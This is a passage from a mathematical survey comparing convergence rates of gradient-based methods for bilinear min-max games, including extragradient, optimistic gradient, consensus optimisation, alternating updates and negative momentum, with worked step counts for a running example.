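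Dividing by R₁ − R₂ costs the factor of √2 mentioned earlier, which is 1/√(1 − 4η²σmax²). Finally, they replace the faster of the two decaying terms by the slower one and use 1 − u ≤ e^(−u). The result is

‖z_t‖ ≤ 4√2 r·exp(−t/(16κ²)),

and solving for t gives the number of steps. On the running example it is 1,600 × ln(5.66 × 10⁶), or about 24,900.

### The best exponent

Liang and Stokes's step size is well below the stability threshold. Increasing it speeds up convergence in the weakest direction, where s is small. It also speeds up convergence in the strongest direction until ησmax = 1/2, then slows it down. The exponent is best when the two directions converge equally fast, and Zhang and Yu solve this condition in closed form. As κ grows, the best ησmax tends to the threshold 1/√3. At that threshold, the weakest direction has s² = 1/(3κ²), so |λ| ≈ 1 − 1/(6κ²).

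For κ = 10, the best step size is 0.5767/σmax and the exponent is 0.99833, so a millionfold reduction takes an estimated 8,270 steps.

This step size is only 0.1% below the threshold. Raising it by 1% makes the error in the strongest direction grow by 1.3% per step. If σmax has to be estimated, ησmax = 1/2 is a better choice because it leaves a margin of 15%. The estimated number of steps is then about 11,010.

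The weights 2 and −1 are not optimal either. In Zhang and Yu's example, with σ = 1 and a coefficient of 1/2 on the current gradient, changing the previous gradient's coefficient from 1/4 to 1/3 lowers the exponent from 0.966 to 0.956. These exponents imply that a millionfold reduction takes about 310 steps instead of 400. Updating the players in turn lowers the exponent further.

### Why the guarantee is three times the estimate

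Most of the difference between 24,900 and 8,270 steps comes from Liang and Stokes's smaller step size, not from finite-time analysis. At their step size, the exact exponent already implies about 22,060 steps, which accounts for about 13,800 of the 16,600 extra steps. The speed is nearly proportional to η², and their η²σmax² is 1/8, while the best value is close to 1/3 and makes convergence about 8/3 times as fast. The constant 4√2 adds about 2,770 steps, and rounding the exponent to 1 − 1/(16κ²) adds about 40.

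Nearly all of the 2,770 steps come from looseness in the proof. If the two starting points coincide, the error in a direction with s < 1/2 is |λ|/√(1 − 4s²) times |λ|^t, ignoring the contribution of the fast-decaying root. For the weakest direction, the factor multiplying |λ|^t is 1.002. Dividing by R₁ − R₂ in the proof adds a factor of √2, but this factor comes from the strongest direction, which needs under 200 steps. At this step size, the method needs about 22,070 steps in the worst case.

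The same formula shows that the asymptotic estimate is reliable here. At the best step size, the extra factor is 1.005 in both directions, and the worst case from coinciding starting points is 8,270 steps. Zhang and Yu's theorem gives only the exponent, so it could not have established this on its own.

De Montbrun and Renault, in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, prove a finite-time bound that allows the larger step size. Their bound has the exact exponent, which they show cannot be improved, and an explicit constant for almost every η below the threshold. At Liang and Stokes's step size, the constant barely improves, from 5.66 to 5.65 in the same units. At the best step size, the constant is 7.9, and the bound on the number of steps falls to about 9,500.

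| Basis of the count | ησmax | Steps for a millionfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Stokes, finite-time bound | 0.354 | 24,900 |
| Exact exponent at the same step size | 0.354 | 22,060 |
| De Montbrun and Renault, finite-time bound | 0.577 | 9,500 |
| Zhang and Yu, exponent only | 0.577 | 8,270 |

The theorem's constant grows without limit as any singular value approaches 1/(2η), where the two roots coincide. When they coincide exactly, the theorem gives only a slightly slower rate with an unspecified constant. Adding a third singular value of 0.867 to the running example would cause this problem, but it would have little effect on the method itself. If the two starting points coincide, the error in that direction after t steps is √(1 + t²)·2^(−t/2) times its initial size, which peaks at 1.12 and is below 1 from the fifth step on. The constant becomes large because a single bound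 combines the worst transient in any direction with the slowest decay in any direction. Bounding each direction separately would avoid this.

### Results from 2026

*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) extends this analysis to games whose players choose probabilities, and finds the same quadratic equation near equilibrium, but does not improve the constant. Its algorithm has no step size to tune, because the length of the accumulated regret vectors sets an effective one. Nearby iterates converge to the equilibrium if this effective step size times the largest singular value of a centred payoff matrix settles below 1/√3. In the paper's experiments on random games, the algorithm's median speed, measured by the logarithm of the exponent, was 0.72 times that of a hand-tuned optimistic gradient method. The rates are local and asymptotic,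 so they don't bound the number of steps needed from an arbitrary start.

*Accelerating Min-Max Optimization via Power-Law Stepsizes* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) considers guarantees that hold for all games with a given σmax, however small σmin is. No single linear rate can hold for all these games, because κ is unbounded. After T steps, the gradient norm along a direction σ is about σ·exp(−η²σ²T/2) times the starting distance. This is largest at σ = 1/(η√T), where the norm is about 0.61/(η√T) times the starting distance. Earlier work proved that this order, T^(−1/2), is the best possible for a constant step size. Under Liang and Stokes's step size, the weak direction of the running example is this worst case at T = 800, and its gradient norm decays faster than the uniform bound only after that.

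The hard direction changes with T, so no single step size works well for every game. Wu and colleagues vary the step size according to a power law, with most steps short and a few very long. A preliminary analysis of the optimistic gradient method with random step sizes improves the convergence rate to order T^(−0.577).

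## Extragradient, implicit and consensus updates

The optimistic gradient corrects each step with an old gradient. A more direct correction uses the gradient at the point where the step ends:

z_{t+1} = z_t − ηF(z_{t+1}).

This update is called implicit because z_{t+1} appears on both sides. Repeating it gives the proximal point method, which Martinet introduced in 1970. Rockafellar proved in 1976 that it converges linearly on bilinear games. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) treats both methods in its title as practical approximations of the proximal point method.

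### The implicit step and its cost

On a bilinear game the implicit update can be rearranged as z_t = z_{t+1} + ηJz_{t+1}, which is a GDA step run backwards. GDA leaves its circle along a tangent, but the implicit step arrives along the tangent at its end point, so it ends further in. Along a singular direction σ it divides the squared distance by exactly the factor that GDA multiplies it by:

a_new² + b_new² = (a² + b²)/(1 + η²σ²).

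The distance shrinks for every positive η, and larger step sizes shrink it faster. On the running example, a millionfold reduction takes 2,777 steps with η = 1 and six with η = 100.

The difficulty is finding z_{t+1}. For x the solution is

x_{t+1} = (I + η²AA')⁻¹(x_t − ηAy_t),

with a similar formula for y, so each step requires solving a linear system. With neural networks the equations are generally nonlinear, which is why Gidel and colleagues call implicit methods impractical. An iterative solver doesn't remove the difficulty either. The system's matrix, I + ηJ, has a condition number close to 1 when η is small, but the condition number approaches κ as η grows. At η = 100 it is 9.95 on the running example, where κ = 10. A very long implicit step is therefore about as hard to compute as the original game is to solve.

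### Guessing the next gradient

Practical methods replace F(z_{t+1}) with an estimate. GDA uses the current gradient, F(z_t). The optimistic gradient method uses 2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}), which would be exact if the last change in the gradient repeated. Extragradient, which Korpelevich published in 1976, uses the gradient at its trial point, F(z_t − ηF(z_t)).

To compare these guesses, write a pair of parameters as a complex number and let s = ησ, as before. Each method then multiplies the pair by a number, which for the optimistic gradient is the larger root of its quadratic:

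| Method | Multiplier per step | Expansion for small s |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 1/(1 − is) | 1 + is − s² − is³ + … |
| GDA | 1 + is | 1 + is |
| Extragradient | 1 + is − s² | 1 + is − s² |
| Optimistic gradient | ½(1 + 2is + √(1 − 4s²)) | 1 + is − s² − s⁴ − … |

The term −s² pulls the parameters towards the solution. Extragradient and the optimistic gradient both reproduce this term, but GDA does not. Mokhtari and colleagues reach the same conclusion by approximating the inverse matrix above. Replacing the inverse with I gives GDA, and replacing it with I − η²AA' gives extragradient once terms of order η³ are dropped. They also show that extragradient and the optimistic gradient match the implicit step to second order in η on any smooth game.

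Each step of extragradient multiplies the squared distance by 1 − s² + s⁴ = (1 + s⁶)/(1 + s²), compared with 1/(1 + s²) for the implicit method. Extragradient is therefore slower at the same step size, but only slightly when s is small. The optimistic gradient can be faster than both. At s = 0.3 the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 0.917 under the implicit method, 0.918 under extragradient and, after the first few steps, 0.900 under the optimistic gradient. The practical methods converge because they approximate the implicit method, but approximating it more closely doesn't necessarily make them faster.

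Adding more trial steps confirms this. Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2020), in *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods*, study methods that repeat the substitution w ← z_t − ηF(w) k times, starting from w = z_t. One substitution is GDA, two are extragradient, and infinitely many give the implicit step if ησmax < 1. On a bilinear game the multiplier is the geometric series 1 + is + … + (is)^k, so the squared distance changes by a factor of

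|1 − (is)^(k+1)|²/(1 + s²).

With the best step size for each k, the running example needs about 2,805 iterations for k = 2, 1,672 for k = 3 and 2,791 for k = 4. Each iteration makes k gradient calls, so the totals are about 5,610, 5,020 and 11,160 calls. Increasing k from 2 to 3 therefore reduces the total number of calls by about a tenth, but increasing it from 3 to 4 more than doubles the total.

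### Separate trial and update steps

Extragradient becomes more flexible if the trial step has its own size γ:

w_t = z_t − γF(z_t), z_{t+1} = z_t − ηF(w_t).

Liang and Stokes call this the modified predictive method. Its matrix is M = I − ηJ + ηγJ². Along a singular direction, each step multiplies the pair by λ = 1 − ηγσ² + iησ, and

|λ|² = (1 − ηγσ²)² + η²σ².

M is a polynomial in J and therefore normal, so the largest |λ| over all singular values is already a finite-time bound.

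The formula separates two effects. The product ηγ sets the strength of the inward pull, while η alone sets the outward drift that GDA also has. The method converges exactly when the pull is stronger in every direction, which requires

η < 2γ/(1 + γ²σmax²).

With equal steps this reduces to the condition ησmax < 1 from the Schur test. The factor is then 1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴, which falls until η²σ² = 1/2 and rises again symmetrically. The best step size makes the weakest and strongest directions equally slow, so η²σmin² + η²σmax² = 1, which gives

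η = 1/√(σmax² + σmin²), |λ|² = 1 − κ²/(κ² + 1)².

On the running example |λ|² is 0.9902, and a millionfold reduction takes 2,805 iterations, or 5,610 gradient calls. The optimistic gradient needs about 8,270 calls at its best step size. Extragradient needs fewer calls here, although it makes two per iteration, because it allows steps up to 1/σmax instead of 0.577/σmax. At the same small step size, the two methods need nearly the same number of iterations, so extragradient makes about twice as many calls. Extragradient's best step is also only 0.5% below the stability limit. If both methods use steps about 13% below their limits, extragradient needs roughly 7,400 calls and the optimistic gradient 11,010.

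Unequal steps do much better. If η shrinks while γ grows so that their product β = ηγ stays fixed, the drift term η²σ² disappears and λ tends to 1 − βσ². The best product is β = 2/(σmax² + σmin²), for which the exponent tends to

(κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1).

Zhang and Yu prove that no other choice of trial and update steps gives a smaller exponent. For large κ, this exponent is about 1 − 2/κ², compared with 1 − 1/(2κ²) for equal steps, so convergence is four times as fast. On the running example, the limit is 691 iterations, or 1,382 calls. An update step of 0.01 with a trial step of 198 already reaches this count.

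A trial step of 198 is harmless in a bilinear game because the gradient field is linear, so a gradient measured far away still describes the field nearby. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, but a moderate imbalance between the two steps can still help on nonlinear games. Zhang and Yu trained a small GAN to learn the mean of a normal distribution, with a sigmoid applied to the discriminator's linear output. Extragradient converged better with a trial step of 2 and an update step of 0.02 than with both steps at 0.2, although the product of the steps was 0.04 in both cases.

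Methods that remember more than the current point can improve on the κ² dependence. The lower bounds for such methods are of order κ, and extragradient can reach that order if it periodically restarts from an average of its iterates, as *Optimal Extragradient-Based Bilinearly-Coupled Saddle-Point Optimization* (2022) recounts.

### Consensus optimisation

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, arrived at nearly the same correction from a different starting point. At a solution both players' gradients are zero, so they added a penalty on the size of the gradients to both players' losses:

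R(z) = ½|F(z)|².

Both players reduce R as well as pursuing their own goals, hence the name consensus optimisation. With a penalty weight γ, the update is

z_{t+1} = z_t − η[F(z_t) + γ∇R(z_t)].

On a bilinear game ∇R(z) = J'Jz, so the matrix of the method is I − ηJ − ηγJ'J. Because J' = −J, this equals I − ηJ + ηγJ², which is the matrix of the modified predictive method, as Liang and Stokes noticed. The penalty weight corresponds to the trial step, and all the step counts above carry over. The limit of very unequal steps is gradient descent on the penalty alone, or Hamiltonian gradient descent.

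The two methods behave differently once a player's own loss has curvature. Take a single player who minimises −½x², so that F(x) = −x. The only point with zero gradient is x = 0, where the loss is at its maximum. The modified predictive method multiplies x by 1 + η + ηγ, so it correctly moves away from the maximum. Consensus optimisation multiplies x by 1 + η − ηγ, so for γ > 1 and a small η it converges to the maximum. This happens because its penalty is smallest wherever the gradient is zero, even at a maximum of the loss.

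Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger found that minimising R alone worked poorly in practice, and they note that it can lead to unstable stationary points or to local minima of R that are not stationary points of the game. Keeping F in the update reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. In later work on the Dirac-GAN, Mescheder and colleagues warn that consensus optimisation can create spurious points of attraction.

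Their local convergence theorem covers zero-sum games in which the Jacobian of F (the matrix of its derivatives) is invertible at the solution. It states that the method converges from nearby points if η is small enough. The argument uses the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of −F, the direction in which the players move. On a bilinear game, these eigenvalues are ±iσ, with no real part to produce decay. The penalty changes them to −γσ² ± iσ.

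The penalty also adds computation, because its gradient is a derivative of gradients, which neural-network software computes by differentiating through the first gradient calculation. Azizian and colleagues count this extra calculation as two gradient evaluations. On a bilinear game, one extra evaluation is enough, because J'Jz = −F(F(z)) when the solution is at the origin.

### From κ⁴ to κ²

Liang and Stokes prove a finite-time bound for the modified predictive method and consensus optimisation, but it is much weaker than the direct calculation. For any fixed γ they choose

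η = γσmin²/(σmax² + γ²σmax⁴)

and show that every iterate is within ε of the solution after

2κ⁴(1 + 1/(γ²σmax²)) ln(r/ε)

steps, starting from distance r. With γ = 1/σmax, this comes to about 553,000 steps on the running example.

The fourth power comes from the choice of η. Expanding |λ|² gives 1 − 2ηγσ² + η²(σ² + γ²σ⁴), where the second term speeds convergence and the third slows it. Liang and Stokes choose the η that minimises this expression with σmin in the second term and σmax in the third. No single direction has both singular values, so this choice makes η far too small. At their η of 0.005, the method actually needs about 277,000 steps. Raising η to 0.5, with the same trial step, reduces this to about 3,680.

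Mokhtari and colleagues prove that extragradient with equal step sizes needs only order κ² log(1/ε) steps, and they credit Tseng with the same order in 1995. (They define κ as the ratio of the squared singular values, so their κ is κ² here.) Their theorem doesn't specify the constant. Their proof for the optimistic gradient uses η = 1/(40σmax), and with that step size the running example takes about 4.4 million steps. The order in κ alone is therefore a poor guide to training time.

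Azizian and colleagues give explicit constants. For extragradient with η ≤ 1/(4L), where L bounds how fast F can change, they prove that

‖z_t‖² ≤ (1 − ημ − (7/16)η²σmin²)^t ‖z_0‖².

Here μ measures the curvature of the players' own losses, and σmin is a lower bound on the singular values of the Jacobian of F. In a bilinear game, μ = 0, L = σmax, and σmin has its usual meaning. They prove similar bounds for the optimistic gradient and consensus optimisation. For the running example, the table compares the bounds from these theorems with the exact behaviour at the same step sizes.

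| Method and theorem | Guaranteed steps | Steps actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit, Liang and Stokes | 4,717 | 2,777 |
| Modified predictive, Liang and Stokes (γ = 1/σmax) | 553,000 | 277,000 |
| Extragradient, Azizian and colleagues | 101,000 | 44,200 |
| Optimistic gradient, Azizian and colleagues | 363,000 | 44,200 |
| Consensus, Azizian and colleagues | 5,510 | 2,760 |

The consensus update has a bound of order κ². Its step size is much smaller than its penalty weight, so it benefits from the effect that Zhang and Yu identified. The bounds for extragradient and the optimistic gradient are looser than bounds derived only for bilinear games could be, but they also apply to nonlinear games.

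This generality is useful when a game is almost bilinear. Consider (ε/2)(x² − y²) + xy, where each player's loss has a small curvature ε of its own. Proofs designed for bilinear games don't apply when ε is positive, and proofs that rely only on the curvature give extragradient a factor of about 1 − ε/4, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so the bound becomes useless. Azizian and colleagues obtain a factor of about 1 − 1/64 however small ε is, because their bound adds the contribution of the players' interaction to that of each player's curvature.

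### High-resolution differential equations

Another way to study these methods is to replace their steps with continuous motion. If z_t is close to a smooth curve z evaluated at time ηt, then

(z_{t+1} − z_t)/η = z' + (η/2)z'' + …,

where the primes on z denote time derivatives. Letting η tend to zero turns GDA, extragradient and the optimistic gradient into the same equation, z' = −F(z). On a bilinear game its solutions circle the saddle point at a constant distance. The ordinary limit therefore can't distinguish the methods that converge from the one that diverges.

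Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis (2021), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, keep the terms of order η. The left-hand side becomes z' + (η/2)z'', and the right-hand sides differ:

- GDA: −F(z)
- Extragradient: −F(z) + ηJF(z)
- Optimistic gradient: −F(z) − ηJz'

Since z' is approximately −F(z), the two corrections agree to this order. Solutions of the form e^(μt) along a singular direction have μ ≈ iσ + ησ²/2 for GDA and μ ≈ iσ − ησ²/2 for the other two. One step corresponds to a time η, so the distance grows by a factor of about e^(η²σ²/2) per step under GDA and shrinks by the same factor under the other two. These factors agree with the discrete calculations when ησ is small.

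The lookahead method takes several ordinary GDA steps and then moves only a fraction α of the way from its starting point to the result. Chavdarova and colleagues observe that lookahead's equation for two inner steps resembles extragradient's. On a bilinear game the resemblance is exact, because two-step lookahead is the modified predictive method with a trial step of η/2 and an update step of 2αη. By the convergence condition above, it converges for small η exactly when α < 1/2.

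Chavdarova and colleagues prove that the flows for extragradient and the optimistic gradient converge on bilinear games for every step size η, but they point out that the discrete methods converge only when η is small enough. At ησ = 2, the optimistic gradient's flow shrinks the distance to the solution by a factor of e in the time of one step, while the discrete method roughly quadruples it. A proof about the flow thus shows that some step sizes work, but finding them and the number of steps they require takes a separate argument.

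Li and Yang (2024), in *Last-iterate convergence of modified predictive method via high-resolution differential equation*, prove that the modified predictive method's flow converges if the trial step γ is more than twice the update step η. They give no rate for the discrete method. Their condition excludes ordinary extragradient, where the steps are equal, and is four times as strict as necessary, since the flow converges whenever γ > η/2. The discrete condition η < 2γ/(1 + γ²σmax²) reduces to the same inequality when both steps are small.

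A convergence guarantee for a flow may be weaker for the discrete method. For convex-concave games, Chavdarova and colleagues prove that the gradient norm along the optimistic gradient's flow is at most of order 1/√t at time t. For the discrete method with η ≤ 1/(16L), they prove a bound of order 1/√n only for the smallest gradient norm among the first n iterates. They show that the last iterate's gradient norm tends to zero, but give no rate.

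## Alternating updates, negative momentum and centripetal corrections

Extragradient and the optimistic gradient usually update both players simultaneously. GAN practitioners more often update one network and then use its new parameters to update the other, as Gidel and colleagues note in their work on momentum. Alternating needs no extra gradients, because each step still computes one gradient in x and one in y, and so counts as one gradient call. Alternation stops GDA from spiralling outwards and roughly doubles the speed of several methods that already converge.

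### Alternating GDA goes round an ellipse

In the small game σab, with s = ησ, alternating GDA is

a_new = a − sb, b_new = b + s·a_new.

Each half-step is a shear, which slides points parallel to one axis and preserves area. The full update matrix has rows (1, −s) and (s, 1 − s²), and its determinant is 1, compared with 1 + s² for simultaneous GDA. Its two eigenvalues therefore multiply to 1 and can't both lie inside the unit circle, so no step size makes the method converge.

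When s < 2, both eigenvalues lie on the unit circle. Substituting the update shows that a² + b² − s·ab stays constant, so the iterates remain on an ellipse whose long axis is √((2 + s)/(2 − s)) times its short one. At s = 0.1, the long axis is 5% longer than the short one. At s = 1, the parameters return exactly to their starting point every six steps. When s ≥ 2, the curve is no longer an ellipse and the iterates can diverge, so Gidel and colleagues' claim that they stay bounded at every step size holds only if ησmax < 2.

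*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that the strategies cycle and that a player using gradient descent in this order has bounded regret no matter how the opponent updates. It illustrates the cycle with 125 steps on the game xy, starting from (35, 35) with η = 1/2. By the formulas above, the players circle the solution ten times, at distances between about 38 and 49.5.

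Bounded iterates make averaging work much better. Adding up T steps gives

Aȳ = (x_0 − x_T)/(ηT), A'x̄ = (y_T − y_0)/(ηT),

where x̄ averages x_1 to x_T and ȳ averages y_0 to y_{T−1}. Simultaneous GDA obeys nearly the same identity, but there the numerators grow. Here they stay bounded at a fixed step size, so the average approaches the solution at rate O(1/T). On the running example with η = 1/σmax, its distance is at most about 20/T times the starting distance. A millionfold reduction takes 2 × 10⁷ steps, compared with 4 × 10¹⁴ for the average of simultaneous GDA.

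*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2025) extends the O(1/T) rate to games whose players choose probabilities, provided that the step size is small and some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. The theorem bounds the duality gap of the average iterate, not of the last iterate. In the paper's rock-paper-scissors run, the last iterate first hits the boundary of the allowed region, then settles into a cycle inside that region. For games without such an equilibrium, the paper proves the rate only locally. Worst cases computed numerically for runs of up to 50 steps suggest that alternating GDA achieves O(1/T) more generally, while simultaneous GDA appears limited to O(1/√T).

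### From one characteristic polynomial to the other

Zhang and Yu found a rule that converts the analysis of any simultaneous method into that of its alternating version. Split each coefficient matrix A_i of the method into a part L_i, through which x influences y, and a remainder U_i. With A_0 = −I, define

p(λ, γ) = det Σ (γL_i + U_i)λ^(k−i),

where i runs from 0 to k, the number of past iterates that the method uses. The simultaneous method has characteristic polynomial p(λ, 1), and the alternating method has p(λ, λ). The reason is that a solution of the form λ^t grows by a factor λ in one step, so giving y the newer x multiplies that influence by λ.

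In a bilinear game, the influence of x on y always appears multiplied by the influence of y on x, which produces the σ² in the polynomial. Alternation therefore multiplies the σ² term of GDA by λ:

- simultaneous: (λ − 1)² + s² = 0
- alternating: (λ − 1)² + s²λ = 0

The second equation has constant term 1, which is the determinant found above.

For the optimistic gradient, Zhang and Yu let both players multiply the current gradient by α, while x and y multiply the previous gradient by β₁ and β₂. The alternating method converges exactly when every singular value satisfies

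- (α − β₁)(α − β₂) > 0,
- (α + β₁)(α + β₂)σ² < 4, and
- (1 + αβ₁σ²)(1 + αβ₂σ²) > (1 + β₁β₂σ²)².

With the usual weights, α = 2η and β₁ = β₂ = η, these conditions reduce to ησmax < 2/3, which allows larger steps than the simultaneous condition, ησmax < 1/√3. Zhang and Yu prove that alternation always enlarges the convergence region of the optimistic gradient. For extragradient, they prove this only under a restriction on the step sizes. When the trial and update steps are equal, the limit is ησmax < 1 for both simultaneous and alternating updates.

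The larger benefit of alternation is faster convergence. Under simultaneous updates, the GDA part of each step cancels about half of the optimistic correction's inward pull. Alternation removes this cancellation, so the net inward pull doubles. The same happens with extragradient. The table applies the polynomials to the running example, using the best step size in each case. Its counts come from asymptotic exponents.

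| Method | Limit on ησmax, simultaneous | Calls | Limit on ησmax, alternating | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | diverges | – | cycles below 2 | – |
| Momentum, −1/2 for x and 0 for y | never converges | – | 1.414 | 6,210 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.577 | 8,270 | 0.667 | 3,110 |
| Extragradient, equal steps | 1 | 5,610 | 1 | 2,760 |

Li and Huang find that alternation likewise raises the step size limit to 2/3 and doubles the speed of their single-call regret matching algorithm. In 16 of their alternating runs, the effective step size settled between 1/√3 and 2/3. When they restarted trajectories with step sizes in this range, simultaneous updates moved away from the equilibrium, while alternating updates converged to it.

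### Memory for one player only

The fastest alternating method that Zhang and Yu analyse with one call per step lets x use its previous gradient and gives y a plain step:

x_{t+1} = x_t − αAy_t + βAy_{t−1}, y_{t+1} = y_t + αA'x_{t+1}.

With α = √2/σmax and β = √2σmax/(σmax² + σmin²), the exponent is √((κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1)), or about 1 − 1/κ² for large κ. The running example then takes 1,382 steps. Extragradient with a very small update step has the square of this exponent but makes two calls per iteration, so the two methods are equally fast per call.

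Zhang and Yu give no constant for this rate, but the constant matters here. At κ = 10, α and β are 1.414 and 1.400, so x's two gradient terms nearly cancel, and its update depends only weakly on y's position, while y's update depends strongly on x's. If only x's weak coordinate starts away from the solution and the method begins with equal current and previous gradients, the distance first grows 4.6-fold. In the worst case, a millionfold reduction takes about 1,540 steps. Multiplying both of x's coefficients by 10 and dividing y's by 10 leaves the exponent unchanged and removes nearly all of this growth.

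### Why negative momentum needs alternation

Momentum adds a multiple of the last displacement to each step:

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηAy_t + β₁(x_t − x_{t−1}),

and similarly for y with coefficient β₂. In minimisation, a positive coefficient speeds up progress along a steady direction. In a game that rotates, it carries the players further outwards. Gidel and colleagues proposed negative coefficients, which act like friction.

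Friction alone is not enough. If both players use the same coefficient β and s is small, the characteristic polynomials imply that each step multiplies the squared distance by approximately

- 1 + s²(1 + β)/(1 − β)³ with simultaneous updates,
- 1 + 2βs²/(1 − β)³ with alternating updates.

At β = −1/2 these are 1 + 0.148s² for simultaneous GDA and 1 − 0.296s² for alternating GDA. Negative momentum weakens the outward drift of simultaneous GDA but doesn't reverse it. Alternating GDA has no outward drift, so the slight inward pull from negative momentum is enough to make it converge. Gidel and colleagues proved that simultaneous GDA with momentum diverges when both players use the same coefficient and it is at least −1/16. Zhang and Yu proved that it never converges, whatever the coefficients.

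Their exact conditions for alternating momentum, again for every singular value, are

- |β₁β₂| < 1,
- |2 + β₁ + β₂ − s²| < 3 + β₁β₂,
- s² < 4(1 + β₁)(1 + β₂), and
- s²β₁β₂ < (1 − β₁β₂)(2β₁β₂ − β₁ − β₂).

The last condition requires at least one coefficient to be negative. If both were nonnegative, the left side would be at least zero. The right side would be at most zero, because β₁ + β₂ ≥ 2√(β₁β₂) ≥ 2β₁β₂ when β₁β₂ < 1.

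Gidel and colleagues proved linear convergence of the last iterate for β₁ = −1/2, β₂ = 0 and η ≤ 1/σmax. They state that the squared distance shrinks by a factor of max(1/2, 1 − η²σmin²/4) per step, up to an unspecified constant. This rate is slightly too fast, because the roots of their own polynomial give a factor of about 1 − 2η²σmin²/9, which agrees with Zhang and Yu. At η = 1/σmax, the running example takes about 12,410 steps.

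The conditions above allow step sizes up to √2/σmax. Near that limit, Zhang and Yu's best exponent for these coefficients is about 1 − 2/(9κ²), which gives the 6,210 steps in the table. With β₁ = β₂ = −0.2 and a step size just below 1.6/σmax, the same polynomial gives only about 4,650 steps.

### Negative momentum beyond bilinear games

These results all rely on the eigenvalues of a linear iteration. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, prove the first global guarantee for convex-concave games in general. Their method alternates, with β = −1/2 for both players and η = 1/(5L), where L bounds how fast the gradient can change. For every T they show that

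(1/T) Σ ‖F(z_t)‖² ≤ 300L²‖z_0 − z*‖²/T,

where the sum runs over the first T iterates. The constant is explicit, and nobody has to average any parameters. But the bound covers an iterate chosen uniformly at random, or the best one, and not the last.

Their proof uses a quadratic measure V of position, gradient and last displacement that falls at every step. They chose V with guidance from a computer search over possible proofs, then verified the result symbolically. The proof uses convexity in x and concavity in y separately, at points such as (x_t, y_{t+1}) that the algorithm never visits. The more common approach uses only the monotonicity of F, and so ignores the difference between the players that alternation exploits.

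Earlier work had argued that negative momentum is inherently slow. For games in which each player's own loss has curvature at least μ > 0, it gave a lower bound of order (L/μ)^1.5 log(1/ε) steps, whereas the best first-order methods need order (L/μ) log(1/ε). Shugart and colleagues point out that the lower bound covers only simultaneous updates. With alternation, they prove

‖z_T − z*‖² ≤ 6(1 − μ/(5L))^T ‖z_0 − z*‖²,

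which matches the optimal order. This theorem does concern the last iterate, but a bilinear game has μ = 0, and the factor is then 1.

On an invertible bilinear game, however, the inequality behind both theorems implies a linear rate for the last iterate. At each step V falls by at least ‖F(z_t)‖²/σmax², which is at least ‖z_t‖²/κ². Their bounds on V then imply that V_1 + … + V_T ≤ 900κ²V_0. Since V never rises, V_T ≤ 900κ²V_0/T. V therefore shrinks by a factor of at least e every 900eκ² steps. The squared distance never exceeds V/50, and V_0 is at most 300 times the initial squared distance, so these bounds guarantee a millionfold reduction on the running example after about 7.3 million steps. The roots of the polynomial imply that about 233,000 steps are enough at this step size.

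The tuned negative momentum settings above are not optimal on bilinear games, even though the lower bound fails under alternating updates. They still need order κ² steps, whereas restarted extragradient needs order κ.

### Centripetal acceleration

Peng, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Training GANs with Centripetal Acceleration*, start from mechanics. When an object moves round a circle at constant speed, its acceleration points to the centre. GDA's velocity is −F(z), so the change in −F between two steps approximates this acceleration. Adding a multiple of it gives

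z_{t+1} = z_t − αF(z_t) − β[F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1})].

When α = β, this update is the optimistic gradient method. Peng and colleagues also derive it as a Jacobian-free approximation to consensus optimisation, which leads them to choose β much larger than α.

Their main theorem for simultaneous updates doesn't cover that choice. For an invertible A, it proves linear convergence of the last iterate if α + β ≤ 1/σmax and |α − β| ≤ σmin(α + β)²/10. On the running example, α and β can therefore differ by at most 1% of their sum. Peng and colleagues' own demonstration on xy, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, converges but falls outside the theorem. Zhang and Yu's exact conditions are much wider. With b = βσmax, they simplify to

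0 < α < 2β(1 − b²)/(1 + b²).

Within this range, setting β ≈ 0.75/σmax and α ≈ 0.42/σmax reduces the number of steps in the running example from 8,270 to about 6,100, so a larger β helps.

Peng and colleagues state rates for two special cases, both with an unspecified constant C, and both statements contain errors. For α = β, they allow steps up to 1/σmax, but the method already fails at 0.577/σmax, and their own general condition permits only 1/(2σmax). In the second case, an alternating method, x takes plain steps and y uses the centripetal correction, with α ≤ 1/(√2σmax). They bound the squared distance by C(1 − α²σmin² + α⁴σmin⁴)^(2t). However, the update matrix in each direction has determinant 1 − α²σ² and complex eigenvalues, so the squared distance actually shrinks by a factor of 1 − α²σmin² per step. The method therefore converges, but about half as fast as stated. At the largest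 permitted step, the running example takes about 5,510 steps instead of 2,770.

Peng and colleagues also extend their convergence results to singular matrices by measuring the distance to the solution with the same null-space component as the starting point.

### The predictive projection variant

The difference between two successive velocities on a circle points to the centre from the middle of the arc, so it is misdirected when applied at the end of the arc. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Training GANs with predictive projection centripetal acceleration*, aim to remove this error. They take a trial step to w = z − γF(z), compute D = F(w) − F(z), and subtract from D its component along F(z) to get P. The update is z − αF(z) − βP.

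On a bilinear game, the projection subtracts nothing. D equals −γJ²z, and its inner product with Jz is zero because J is skew-symmetric. The update matrix is therefore I − αJ + βγJ², the same as that of the modified predictive method with update step α and trial step βγ/α. In one experiment by Li and colleagues on a quadratic game with curvature, which is not bilinear, their method converged where the modified predictive method diverged, though they tried only one set of parameters.

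Their last-iterate theorem assumes a square invertible A and has explicit constants. For α < σmin²/σmax³ and βγ = σmin²/σmax⁴, starting from distance r, the iterates come within ε of the solution after

2κ⁴ ln(r/ε)/(1 − α²σmax⁶/σmin⁴)

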